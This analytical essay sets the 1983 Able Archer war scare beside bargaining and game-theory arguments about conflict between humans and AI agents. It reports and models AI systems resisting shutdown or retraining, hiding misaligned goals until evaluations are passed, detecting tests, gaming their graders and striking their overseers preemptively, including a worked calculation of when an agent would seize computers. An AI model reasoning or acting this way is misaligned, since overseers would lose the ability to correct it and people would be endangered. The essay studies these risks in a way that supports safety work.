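Able Archer 83 ran from 7 to 11 November. Some accounts wrongly say it began on 2 November, which Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) corrects using an American air force report. It was a command post exercise, in which headquarters staff practised their procedures without moving armies. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) published NATO's summary of the scenario. In the scenario, "Orange", representing the Warsaw Pact, had invaded Western Europe and used chemical weapons. NATO's commander asked for permission to use nuclear weapons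 against fixed targets in Eastern Europe. The strikes failed to stop the invasion, and the exercise ended after a second round on the morning of 11 November.

Jones found several unusual features in Able Archer 83, though its defenders call it routine. Officers practised new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, with small teams in Washington and London playing their governments' parts. The officers moved from their permanent war headquarters to an alternate one, where they wore gas masks and chemical suits. Several times they called B-52 bomber flights "strikes", usually correcting themselves quickly. PFIAB adds that NATO simulated moving through every stage of alert, and that some American aircraft taxied out with realistic dummy warheads. Able Archer concluded a much larger series of exercises, Autumn Forge, in which 170 flights had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under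 radio silence.

Other features of the exercise should have reassured the Soviets. According to NATO's summary, the scenario involved less simulated nuclear activity than in earlier years. The White House kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to signal that it was only a rehearsal.

In late October, American bases tightened security after a bomb killed American marines in Beirut, and Washington and London exchanged more coded messages because of the American invasion of Grenada, a former British colony. Soviet intelligence noticed both changes, which could also have been further signs of a coming attack.

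A realistic exercise has to include many of the steps that forces would take before a real attack. Caspar Weinberger, then the American defense secretary, later conceded that the line between the two is "sometimes quite blurred". Soviet officers had a particular reason to suspect that an exercise might hide an attack, since their own war plans used exercises as cover and their army had done the same when it entered Czechoslovakia in 1968. AI agents have since made the opposite mistake and treated real computer systems as part of an exercise.

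### The Soviet alert and General Perroots

PFIAB calls the Warsaw Pact's military reaction "unparalleled in scale". Soviet forces suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Some forces stood at ten minutes' readiness around the clock, with targets already assigned. In 2021 the US government released intelligence suggesting that the Soviet 4th Air Army, based in Poland, had orders to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Viktor Yesin, a general then serving in the Soviet missile forces, recalled that his unit went on combat alert but never came close to launching.

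According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain, headquarters sent its stations urgent telegrams on 8 or 9 November reporting an alert at American bases. American forces had declared no such alert.

Leonard Perroots, the general in charge of intelligence for the US air forces in Europe, saw that parts of the Soviet forces were moving to an unusual state of readiness, but he decided not to raise the American alert level in response. If he had raised it, the KGB's mistaken telegram about an American alert would have become true, and Soviet commanders would have seen American forces preparing for combat under cover of an exercise, as they had been told to expect.

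The board called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed" (National Security Archive, 2015). Nobody had told Perroots that Soviet leaders might fear an attack, so he was relying on instinct. If the Soviet Union had been preparing to strike, the same instinct would have left his aircraft exposed on the ground. The episode troubled him more as the years passed, and a letter he wrote when he retired in 1989 led the board to investigate.

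### Did Soviet leaders expect war?

PFIAB had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. It admitted that it was hard to gauge how worried they were. The American government kept the report secret until 2015, and its release revived the argument among historians. An earlier CIA study (1997) had also judged that the Soviet alarm was closer to genuine fear than to propaganda.

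Some Soviet documents support this. On 19 November 1983 the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for aggression. A newspaper article is poor evidence of what a minister privately believed, but the General Staff's confidential journal made the same point to Soviet officers three months later, which is better evidence. The National Security Archive (2013) also describes a memo to Reagan in which CIA director William Casey reasoned that a government that is only blustering will choose gestures that cost it little. The Soviet military had taken two expensive steps, delaying a troop rotation and ending its help with the harvest.

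Miles thinks that the war scare is largely a myth. He argues that RYAN was still a research project in November 1983. A month earlier, Kryuchkov had told the East Germans that the central decisions about it had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, the East German foreign intelligence chief, considered it a waste of time. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records discussions of a new detection system that were still going on nine months after the exercise. This is strong evidence that Soviet leaders received no computer warning of an attack. It is weaker grounds for dismissing the other half of RYAN, which relied on agents, because they had their orders by February 1983 and did not need a finished computer to follow them.

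Miles has better evidence about the leaders themselves. East German officers knew the exercise's script beforehand and noted that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page about the exercise. Soviet listeners monitored NATO's nuclear release channels and believed they would recognise a genuine order. An East German spy inside NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was lost, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic business.

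Some of Miles's other arguments are weaker. He says that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the scenario turned nuclear, which would be strange if the Soviets feared a disguised attack. But according to PFIAB, the forces returned to normal on 11 November, when the exercise finished. Miles also relies on senior officials who said that Able Archer had never come to their attention, including Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then deputy chief of the General Staff. In an interview that Jones published, Akhromeyev could not remember Able Archer but called Autumn Forge and its airlift "the most dangerous" exercises. Other officials may also have remembered the months of exercises but forgotten the name of the last week. Even so, Akhromeyev insisted that he had not thought war was imminent.

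Both camps quote Andropov's July 1981 remark that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Miles offers it as evidence of a fairly calm view. In the National Security Archive's longer version, Andropov adds, "Maybe I am wrong."

The most frightening testimony comes from Gordievsky, but historians have found no copy of the urgent telegram in the archives open to them. Miles thinks Gordievsky most likely misinterpreted reports of unfounded rumours. Gaps in the record make it difficult to prove either side right. Many Soviet files remain closed. Andropov was governing from his sickbed, where an important conversation might have left no minutes, although his guards recalled no emergency visits. East German intelligence officers shredded many of their papers in 1989 and kept those that made them look competent or peace-loving, which may partly explain the calm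 tone of the surviving files.

The evidence supports the claim that Soviet air units close to NATO territory readied nuclear weapons during the exercise. It is unknown how easily an accident or a rash officer could have turned this into fighting. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that Soviet leaders were about to launch a nuclear attack, and Blank's version, in which software led the superpowers to the brink of war, has the least support.

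### What Washington did not know

In May 1984 the American intelligence agencies told the president that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". If Miles is right, the agencies were correct, but they had little basis for their confidence. They admitted on the estimate's final page that they had inadequate information about how the Soviets read American exercises. In a joint assessment finished just after Able Archer, the Pentagon and the CIA had conceded that nobody knew what would convince Soviet leaders that an American strike was coming.

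Part of what officials didn't know was what US forces themselves were doing. US commanders had considerable freedom in how they exercised their forces, and PFIAB learned that many officials had been unable to match secret American operations with the Soviet activity that might have been a response. The US government also removed every mention of Able Archer, and of the Soviet reaction to it, from the version of the estimate it gave its NATO allies. When NATO's historian interviewed senior participants in 2006, none remembered a war scare.

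The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wanted analysts to set out each serious explanation, with its probability and the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it, instead of arguing only for the most likely one. For example, there might be an 80% chance that Soviet talk of war is propaganda and a 20% chance that it reflects real fear. If dismissing real fear would do 50 times as much harm as taking propaganda seriously, the expected harm is 10 units (0.2 × 50) from dismissing the talk and 0.8 units (0.8 × 1) from taking it seriously. The less likely explanation should then guide policy.

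The KGB could have defended RYAN with the same argument, since missing a real attack would have been far worse than reporting many harmless blood drives. But like Richard Perle's case for arming when in doubt, the argument holds only if the precaution doesn't itself alarm the other side. Postponing a provocative exercise wouldn't do so, but moving nuclear weapons out to the airfields would.

A week after Able Archer, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. He also wondered what they had that anyone would want. By June 1984 he was writing that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat."

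## The case that AI agents will face the same pressures

Goldstein argues that two sides may fight even if both reason well and pursue their goals as effectively as they can. An AI agent without human weaknesses such as fear and fatigue might be safer than people making hurried judgements, such as Stanislav Petrov, Leonard Perroots and the duty officers at SAC, but if Goldstein is right, much of the danger would remain.

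### Why two rational sides usually settle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fail to settle their disputes before fighting. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement eventually ends it. Fearon thought that the absence of a world government was not enough to explain this failure, and that the usual arguments from the security dilemma were also incomplete. Suppose a state arms itself for safety and frightens its neighbour into attacking. If the state expected the attack, it should have offered a deal. If it did not expect the attack, it miscalculated, and a full explanation must also show why the neighbour's warnings failed to correct the mistake.

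Goldstein applies a version of Fearon's bargaining model to AI. Two sides, A and B, are dividing a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes whatever survives. With even odds and 20% of the pot destroyed, each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from war. Each will accept any share above 0.4, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to fighting. That range is 0.2 wide, the same amount the war would destroy.

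If both sides are optimistic, there may be no deal that both would accept. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the pot, A puts its own chance of winning at 70%, and B puts its own at 60%. A demands 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the pot and B demands 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which add up to 1.04, more than there is to share. With this level of destruction, no deal is possible whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%. Overconfidence is most dangerous when the sides expect war to destroy little, because a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. If fighting would destroy half the pot, the same two sides would demand only 0.35 and 0.30 and could settle easily.

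Fearon concludes that rational parties fight for essentially two reasons. They may gain by hiding or distorting private information, or they may be unable to commit to a deal that both would like. Goldstein argues that both problems would be unusually bad between people and AI systems.

### Disagreeing about who would win

Two rational sides with the same information should arrive at the same odds, so they could in principle settle any disagreement by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that they don't because each side can gain by bluffing. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but Russia would have said the same thing even if it had no intention of fighting. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning made little difference.

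Strength can be as hard to communicate as resolve. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of improvement, and a state that reveals its plans to prove its strength loses some of the advantage those plans give it.

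Goldstein lists several reasons why the odds would be harder to judge in a conflict with AI. Developers measure AI systems with tests, but nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice exam into a chance of winning a conflict. No such conflict has taken place, and much of it might be fought over computer networks, with poison gas useless against the AI. Training also produces strategies that the developers did not write and often cannot explain, and a system may behave differently in a setting unlike the ones they tested.

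He recognises that uncertainty alone does not prevent a deal, since two sides that know very little might still agree that the odds are even. He therefore gives reasons to expect disagreement. People and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently. People may be so used to obedient software that they rate their own chance of winning at 100%. A bluff is also more likely to work when nobody can check it. An AI agent might also gain by appearing harmless. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of its model Claude. The model reasoned that it should hide its true goal until it had passed all its evaluations.

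Of these reasons, only bluffing would count as fully rational by Fearon's standard. He attributes disagreement between parties with the same evidence to limits on their reasoning, and people who cannot imagine losing to software are wrong. Human psychology therefore becomes part of an argument that was meant to work without it. This barely weakens Goldstein's conclusion, because one of the two parties would be human, and overconfidence on one side can be enough to rule out a deal.

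### Promises that a stronger party would break

Even two sides that agree about the odds can fight if they expect the odds to change. Goldstein describes a two-round version of the model. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose an AI agent has a 10% chance of beating its overseers this year and will have a 90% chance next year. The two sides have a pot worth 1 to divide each year. Whoever wins a war this year keeps both years' pots, minus the fifth that the war destroys.

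Overseers who fight now can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. If they wait, they can get at most the whole pot this year, worth 1. Next year the agent could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from war and would refuse to settle for less, which leaves the overseers at most 0.28. Waiting is worth at most 1.28, so they launch a preventive attack.

Both sides could have done better than by fighting. If the overseers took all of this year's pot and the two sides split next year's equally, the overseers would get 1.5 and the agent 0.5, while the agent expects only 0.16 from a war this year (0.1 × 0.8 × 2). But the agent would have to accept 0.5 next year, when it could get at least 0.72. Even if it sincerely promised to do so, nobody could hold it to the promise once it was strong.

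Slower growth would make peace possible. If the agent's chance of winning rose next year but stayed below 70%, the overseers could get more by waiting than by fighting. Goldstein therefore worries most about sudden jumps in power, which also leave the declining side less time to find allies or reach an understanding. His historical examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. The rising side may also foresee a preventive attack and strike first.

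He gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power between people and AI. Models improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power, a pattern known as scaling laws. Some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew. And AI systems increasingly help build their successors, which could make each improvement speed up the next. This argument is in some tension with his earlier point about tests, because if nobody can convert test scores into odds of victory, nobody knows how far a jump in scores would shift those odds. Still, overseers might act because they feared a shift, even if they couldn't measure it.

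The same problem makes an off-switch hard to bargain over, because the switch is itself a source of power. An agent that accepts it becomes weaker, because its overseers can then stop it at any time, even after it has kept its side of a bargain. They might offer it something in return, such as computing time for its own projects, but whoever holds the switch can take that back. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over high ground such as the Golan Heights, where the winner gains a military advantage in every later dispute. He thinks it would be just as hard to bargain over whether an AI system may improve itself, since permission to improve even a little would give it more power.

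All this applies only to an agent strong enough to refuse shutdown, because overseers do not need to bargain over an off-switch with an agent they can already stop.

### Nowhere obvious to stop

Goldstein's remaining cause concerns how far a war goes more than how it starts. Enemies often limit a war without a formal agreement, as the United States and China did when they fought each other in Korea without attacking each other's territory. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this with focal points, which are solutions that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them. For example, if people will win a prize for all choosing the same positive number without talking to each other, they tend to choose 1. In war, a river, a coastline or the difference between nuclear and other weapons can be a focal point.

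In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. As in Rousseau's stag hunt, each will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same. Schelling thought a limit works best when it applies to both sides, because each can then answer a violation in kind. For example, an army that spares enemy civilians hopes the enemy will also spare its civilians.

An AI system may have no civilians, farmland or cities that humans could refrain from attacking. Its data centres may stand inside human cities, so people could not attack them without killing other people. Even the simple rule of treating others as they have treated you requires each side to be able to respond with a comparable action. Goldstein suggests creating symmetry artificially, for example by publishing a list that pairs each human city with a particular group of computers.

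He may overstate the lack of common ground. Focal points depend on general cultural knowledge, and a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including accounts of rivers that became borders. But the model may have nothing of its own for such a convention to protect.

The difficulty could also arise in much smaller disputes. Overseers might regard pausing an agent, withdrawing its passwords and deleting it as increasingly severe steps. But to an agent with a deadline tonight, a pause until tomorrow might be as bad as deletion. American officials misjudged China's threshold in Korea even though both governments could see the 38th parallel on a map, and an agent's thresholds might have no such visible marker.

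### The prisoner's dilemma

Salib and Goldstein argue in the *Virginia Law Review* that existing law would make matters worse, because it treats an AI system as property that its developer may alter or delete at will. If 40% of a system's goals overlapped with its developer's, the developer would do much better to replace it with a system whose goals overlapped by 80%, and a system capable of resisting would have reason to resist. Police and perhaps soldiers would then side with the developer, so the system would have to consider everyone who might intervene. The developer would get most of the benefit of replacing the system, while the public would bear the risk of retaliation. Threats of legal punishment would do little to deter the system, because it would already expect to lose everything.

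They model this as a game between people and AI in which each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack is anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals. Attacks by people include shutting the AI down, retraining it and taking total control of it. In each cell below, the AI's payoff comes first.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
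| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI's payoff is 1,000 for attacking and nothing for ignoring them. If people ignore the AI, its payoff is 5,000 for attacking and 3,000 for ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking whatever people do, and people do better by attacking whatever the AI does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if they had ignored each other.

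Only the order of the numbers matters, not their exact values, and that order depends on several assumptions. An attacker can seize resources that the victim would have used. Attacks are destructive, and more so when both sides attack. It is also better to attack than to be attacked. Salib and Goldstein expect attacks to be all-out, because a side that only wounds its opponent invites a counterattack. They acknowledge that other games might fit the situation better, including one in which each side would cooperate if it trusted the other. They propose giving AI systems economic rights to make peace valuable enough that attacking is no longer the better choice.

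Each side in this game would attack even if it knew for certain that the other would not, so the conflict does not depend on misperception and better intelligence would not prevent it. In 1983, by contrast, a Soviet commander who knew for certain that Able Archer was only an exercise would have had no reason to arm his aircraft. Salib and Goldstein are describing a different danger from military misperception, and it may be a worse one.

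Fear of destruction could also produce this conflict more directly. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI system with broadly human abilities could come to see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. Totschnig says earlier writers concentrated on systems that pursue assigned goals in unexpected ways and neglected this possibility.

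### When states use the AI

These pressures could also reach AI through the states that use it. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, returns to Posen's three causes of inadvertent escalation: the security dilemma, confusion in wartime, and military plans that favour attack. Johnson argues that AI could worsen all three in a crisis between nuclear-armed states, even though it has no aims of its own.

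Software that helps a navy find submarines in a conventional war may also help it find those that carry an enemy's nuclear missiles, which would create the pressure that Posen feared in the Cold War. The enemy's belief about whether the software can find them matters more than whether it actually can. Johnson notes that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate figures, and compares this to Soviet concerns about American missiles.

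Dependence on digital systems creates a further temptation to strike first. If one side's forces cannot fight without a particular network, the enemy gains by attacking it early, and the side that depends on it has reason to act before that happens. False information could also add confusion. In 2018 people in Hawaii received a mistaken alert that a missile was on its way, and Johnson suggests that an enemy could spread similar alerts on purpose.

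AI could have some stabilising effects, such as helping early-warning systems reject false alarms or tell nuclear weapons from conventional ones. Johnson thinks countries with fewer satellites and radars than the United States and Russia might benefit most. Johnson reasons from theory and past crises, and does not measure how much AI changes the risk. Because the article also emphasises bias and overloaded decision-makers, it supports the claim that AI could worsen human misperception better than it supports Goldstein's claim that AI agents would face the same pressures themselves.

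### What the argument assumes

Goldstein's argument depends on conflicting goals, strategic reasoning and roughly comparable power. Salib and Goldstein expect goals to conflict because developers instil them indirectly, by rewarding behaviour during training, and the system may learn a goal they did not intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to collect apples in a simple game full of monsters, where it could also pick up shields for protection. When they moved it to a version without monsters, it kept collecting shields even though they were now useless. This shows that a learned goal can differ from the intended one, but not that the difference would give an AI a motive for war.

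Language models already reason strategically to some extent. In a simulated nuclear crisis in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), one model wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a coming first strike.

Both models also have only two players. Salib and Goldstein defend this simplification for AI by noting that a million copies of one system may act as a single party if they share a goal and can coordinate. It is harder to defend for the human side, which would include rival companies and governments.

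The most restrictive assumption is that AI systems and humans have comparable power. In 2026, Salib and Goldstein still considered existing systems too weak for genuine strategic competition, since people could turn them off. Goldstein also concedes that his model doesn't apply when an AI system is vastly stronger than humanity, and the bargaining arithmetic shows why. If one side has a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of what is at stake, it will demand about 98% of the total, while the other side can hold out for only about 1%. A deal is still possible in theory, but the weaker side gets almost nothing from it, and the destruction war would cause no longer gives the stronger side much reason to hold back.

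The comparison with states therefore applies to a middle range of power, which an AI system that kept improving would enter and might eventually leave. Passing through that range quickly would shorten the period in which the two sides were matched well enough to fight, but it would also be the kind of sudden shift in power that Goldstein considers most likely to start a war.

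## The case that the comparison with militaries fails

Critics reject the comparison with militaries for two nearly opposite reasons. Some think an AI system with the wrong goals would read its situation correctly and attack people on purpose, which would be worse than a misunderstanding. Others expect AI systems to make fewer mistakes than officers did, because an AI system has no fear or fatigue and no career to protect, and because its developers can examine and change it.

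### A conflict the AI would choose

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, expects any AI that can complete long, difficult tasks to be as persistent as the chess program Stockfish, because events keep disrupting plans. MIRI's *The Problem* describes how Stockfish never plays less than its best and finds a new plan whenever a move spoils the old one. If such an AI had to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way would be an obstacle in the same sense as a wall.

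Shutdown and retraining would also be obstacles, as in the instrumental argument. MIRI adds that developers cannot simply remove a system's resistance to them and keep its usefulness, because both come from the same persistence.

Salib and Goldstein hope that trade could make peace worth more to an AI system than fighting. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), doubt it. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* argues that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. If both claims are true, a much stronger system would have no lasting reason to keep a bargain with people. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively.

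Paul Christiano has a similar worry, based on how developers train AI. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In November 2026, he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a joint warning in Toronto. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), they said that such training rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading.

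Suppose a developer rewards an agent whenever a program passes its tests. The agent can repair the program or quietly change the tests. If both earn the same reward, training strengthens whichever the agent does. A person who checks the tests then becomes an obstacle to the reward. Christiano cited a safety evaluation in which an agent treated people as an obstacle and deceived them to complete its task. One such case shows that an agent can behave this way, but it doesn't show how often an agent would.

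Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen facing the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his estimate that the chance of this within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the risk for the next year alone was closer to 10% than to 1%. That figure depends on his view that developers have about a one in three chance of building superintelligence within a year unless they slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These estimates are one expert's judgements, and there are no past takeovers to check them against.

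In Christiano's account, people would be the ones misperceiving, and the AI would want them to. He expects a system that opposed human control to recruit allies and play people with conflicting aims off against each other. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's example of a government trying to shut down AI while the public cannot tell whether the AI, a technology company or the government itself is causing the trouble. NATO did not want Soviet officers to mistake its Able Archer exercise for an attack, but an AI system of the kind Christiano fears would benefit from such a mistake.

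### Greedy states and insecure states

Charles Glaser's work on states helps show what defenders of this position have to prove. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992), he separates whether an opponent is greedy, meaning that it wants to expand for reasons other than its own safety, from whether it is insecure. He avoids the usual label "status quo" for states that are not greedy, because a state content with its borders may still start a war to protect them.

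The answers matter because the remedies differ, as they do for Jervis's two models. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) gives deterrence as the standard prescription for a greedy state but not for an insecure one.

The AI that MIRI describes is greedy in this sense. It seeks resources and control because they help it achieve its goal, and it would seek them even if nobody threatened it. Promising to leave it alone would not stop it, just as promising Stockfish a draw would not stop it from playing to win. This fits Jervis's deterrence model, and trying to reassure the AI would waste time that people could use to prevent the danger. A concession such as more computing power would also make the system stronger.

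The deterrence model fits a misaligned AI system only partly, though. According to Glaser, the model assumes an opponent that is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defender, takes concessions as weakness, and judges the defender's resolve in one dispute by its behaviour in others. It also assumes the opponent understands that the defender is not greedy, and so knows it would be safe if it kept to itself. A misaligned AI system could not count on that safety, because its overseers would retrain it or shut it down if they discovered its goals, however peacefully it behaved. It would therefore be both greedy and insecure, which Glaser considers the most important type of opponent that both of Jervis's models overlook.

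The deterrence model's remedy, firmness, fits even less well. Deterrence requires a threat that the opponent takes seriously, and MIRI expects a superintelligence to outclass people in military and scientific ability. MIRI in effect accepts the model's diagnosis but thinks firmness would come too late, so it wants governments to halt development before such a system exists.

A deliberate attack can still be motivated partly by fear. Some historians argue that Germany wanted to expand and deliberately provoked the First World War. Glaser replies that to refute the spiral model, they must also show that insecurity did not drive Germany's interest in war. Similarly, logs could prove that an AI agent had planned an attack for weeks without showing whether it was trying to gain something or to avoid being shut down.

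Defenders of the deliberate-conflict position themselves describe a security motive. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI system would have a reason to destroy humanity besides using its resources. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a dangerous rival. Destroying humanity for this reason would be a preventive attack, and the forecast behind it might be accurate.

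A party with both motives might attack out of greed but choose the moment out of fear. Suppose an agent wants control of a company's computers and has a 20% chance of seizing them today, rising to 60% in a year. If it expects to keep running with the same goal, it does better to wait. But if it thinks there is an 80% chance that its overseers will retrain it before the year is out, waiting gives it only a 12% chance of success (0.2 × 0.6), so it acts today. Acting today is better whenever it puts the chance of retraining above two thirds. If it expects retraining only because it misread a routine maintenance notice, the attack is still deliberate, but it happens sooner because of a mistake.

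This reply supports a role for misperception, but it gives less support for reassuring the agent. Reassurance would delay the agent's attempt until it was three times as likely to succeed. That would help people only if they used the extra year to discover and change the agent's goal, or to make the computers harder to seize. Otherwise, they would be better off with a frightened agent that acted early and probably failed.

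The claim that the AI would read its situation correctly is also a prediction about very capable systems. MIRI itself says that an AI's wish to prevent interference may be only a nuisance while the AI is less intelligent than people. Agents in 2026 have mistaken real computer systems for parts of an exercise, so they do not yet read their situations as accurately as this position assumes. There could be a long period in which a system is capable enough to do harm but still makes such errors.

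### What AI lacks

The hopeful argument rests on human weaknesses such as error, anger and fatigue. Replying to Yudkowsky on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan accepted that some AI systems would be dangerous, mainly because governments would deliberately build them that way. He found this no more frightening than the dangerous governments that already exist. He wrote that a greater role for AI made him "a little less worried", since human error and passion had played such a part in nuclear politics. Horowitz makes the narrower point that tired, angry or undertrained people make deadly mistakes in war.

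Organisations also make errors that individual fatigue does not cause. Glaser argues that a state may exaggerate the threats against it because someone inside it benefits. Admiral Tirpitz used faulty strategic analysis to support Germany's naval build-up before the First World War. American supporters of missiles that could each carry several separately aimed warheads exaggerated how close the Soviet Union was to having the same weapon. Armed forces also tend to prefer offensive plans, which alarm the other side more than defensive ones. The KGB officers in London who reported warning signs they did not believe in had careers to protect.

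An AI agent does not get tired, and it has no promotion to win or rival service to outspend. But training could give it incentives similar to those of a military career. Hinton warned in Toronto that producing answers people like is not the same as pursuing the goals they intended. The London officers gave headquarters the reports it liked. If developers rewarded an agent for finding threats, it might learn to do the same, and it could file thousands of reports in the time a human officer takes to write one.

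A lack of fear is less clearly helpful. Fear of a surprise attack can push leaders to strike first, but fear of nuclear war gives them a good reason not to. The argument that AI systems lack human weaknesses is strongest for fatigue and weakest for career concerns. It also has little bearing on errors caused by bad data, such as mistaking sunlight on clouds for a rocket motor.

### What overseers can inspect and change

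An AI agent's intentions are easier to study than those of the states Jervis wrote about, because a developer can run copies of the agent through the same situation many times, changing one detail at a time. Intelligence services had no comparable way to find out how the Soviet air force would have behaved in November 1983 without Able Archer.

Testing nevertheless has a statistical limit. If 1,000 independent trials produce no hostile act, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Across a million real jobs, a rate that high would mean about 3,000 hostile acts. More trials without a hostile act would lower this upper bound, but it would apply to the real jobs only if the trials resembled them.

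Tests may not show how an AI system would behave outside them, and the system may be able to tell that it is being tested. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. MIRI compares such tests to judging whether a candidate would abuse power by watching him play a board game in which he knows he is being observed. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model that had received secret instructions in training kept them secret during evaluations and tried, not very competently, to work out when lying would help it get released. MIRI also fears that penalising dangerous thoughts in training would teach a model to hide them.

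MIRI's comparison is too strong for today's systems, because bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the agent suspects it is being tested, just as a candidate who cheats while knowing he is being watched reveals a good deal. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, and gets weaker as agents get better at recognising tests.

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) addresses the harder case, in which an AI system could succeed in going rogue. He calls such situations "dangerous inputs." His plan is first to make sure that the system follows instructions in safe situations, where a failure would do little harm, and then to give it motives that still hold in dangerous ones. Developers cannot solve this second problem by trial and error, because a single failure might be the catastrophe they are trying to prevent.

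The ability to retrain an agent is the overseers' greatest advantage over a government facing a foreign rival. But according to the instrumental argument, the prospect of retraining also gives the agent a reason to resist. A state that could rewrite an enemy general's loyalties would have little to fear from him afterwards, but he would have a strong reason to act first if he learned of the plan. How much this matters depends on whether agents actually try to keep their goals, and some sceptics argue that the tests in which they seem to do so were designed to produce that result.

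### Horowitz on AI in early warning

Michael Horowitz's 2026 article on strategic stability is the most careful account of how AI might affect military errors. It covers AI that performs a specific military task, such as recognising a missile launch, and sets aside systems that could follow broad instructions and solve new problems by themselves. Its evidence therefore applies to AI that advises commanders, not to autonomous agents. Horowitz also says that militaries have used AI in nuclear systems too little for anyone to measure the effect, so he reasons from theory and earlier technologies.

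His case for worry starts with early-warning systems. A launch detector trained on simulated attacks might fail when a real event did not resemble the simulations. An enemy could also hack it or feed it false signals. A government that trusted the detector completely might remove the duty officers, leaving no one to question a false alarm as Stanislav Petrov did. Even if the officers stayed, they might stop questioning the detector's warnings.

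Horowitz supports this fear of automation bias with experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Participants who did a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid performed worse than those without one. They missed events that the aid did not report, and they followed its bad advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, soldiers operating American Patriot missiles trusted a system that had misidentified friendly aircraft, with fatal results.

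Better equipment can make the combined system of machine and human worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector reports a false attack once in 1,000 days and an alert officer catches 90% of these errors. A false alarm then gets past both once in 10,000 days. A new detector makes this error once in 5,000 days, but the officer comes to trust it and catches only 10% of its errors. A false alarm now gets past both about once in 5,600 days, so the combined error rate has nearly doubled although the detector makes one-fifth as many errors.

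His other worries do not depend on a misreading. Like Johnson, he considers the danger that AI could help a country find an enemy's nuclear submarines, and he adds that drones might track the enemy's mobile missile launchers. Confidence in AI might lead states to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, and fear of losing a very fast conventional war might lead them to launch on warning or let junior commanders decide whether to launch.

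But Horowitz also argues that many of the frightening scenarios assume governments will behave foolishly, when leaders generally want to keep control over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States declared that a person would remain involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use them. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* describes how, after five years of unofficial talks, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the power to start a nuclear war.

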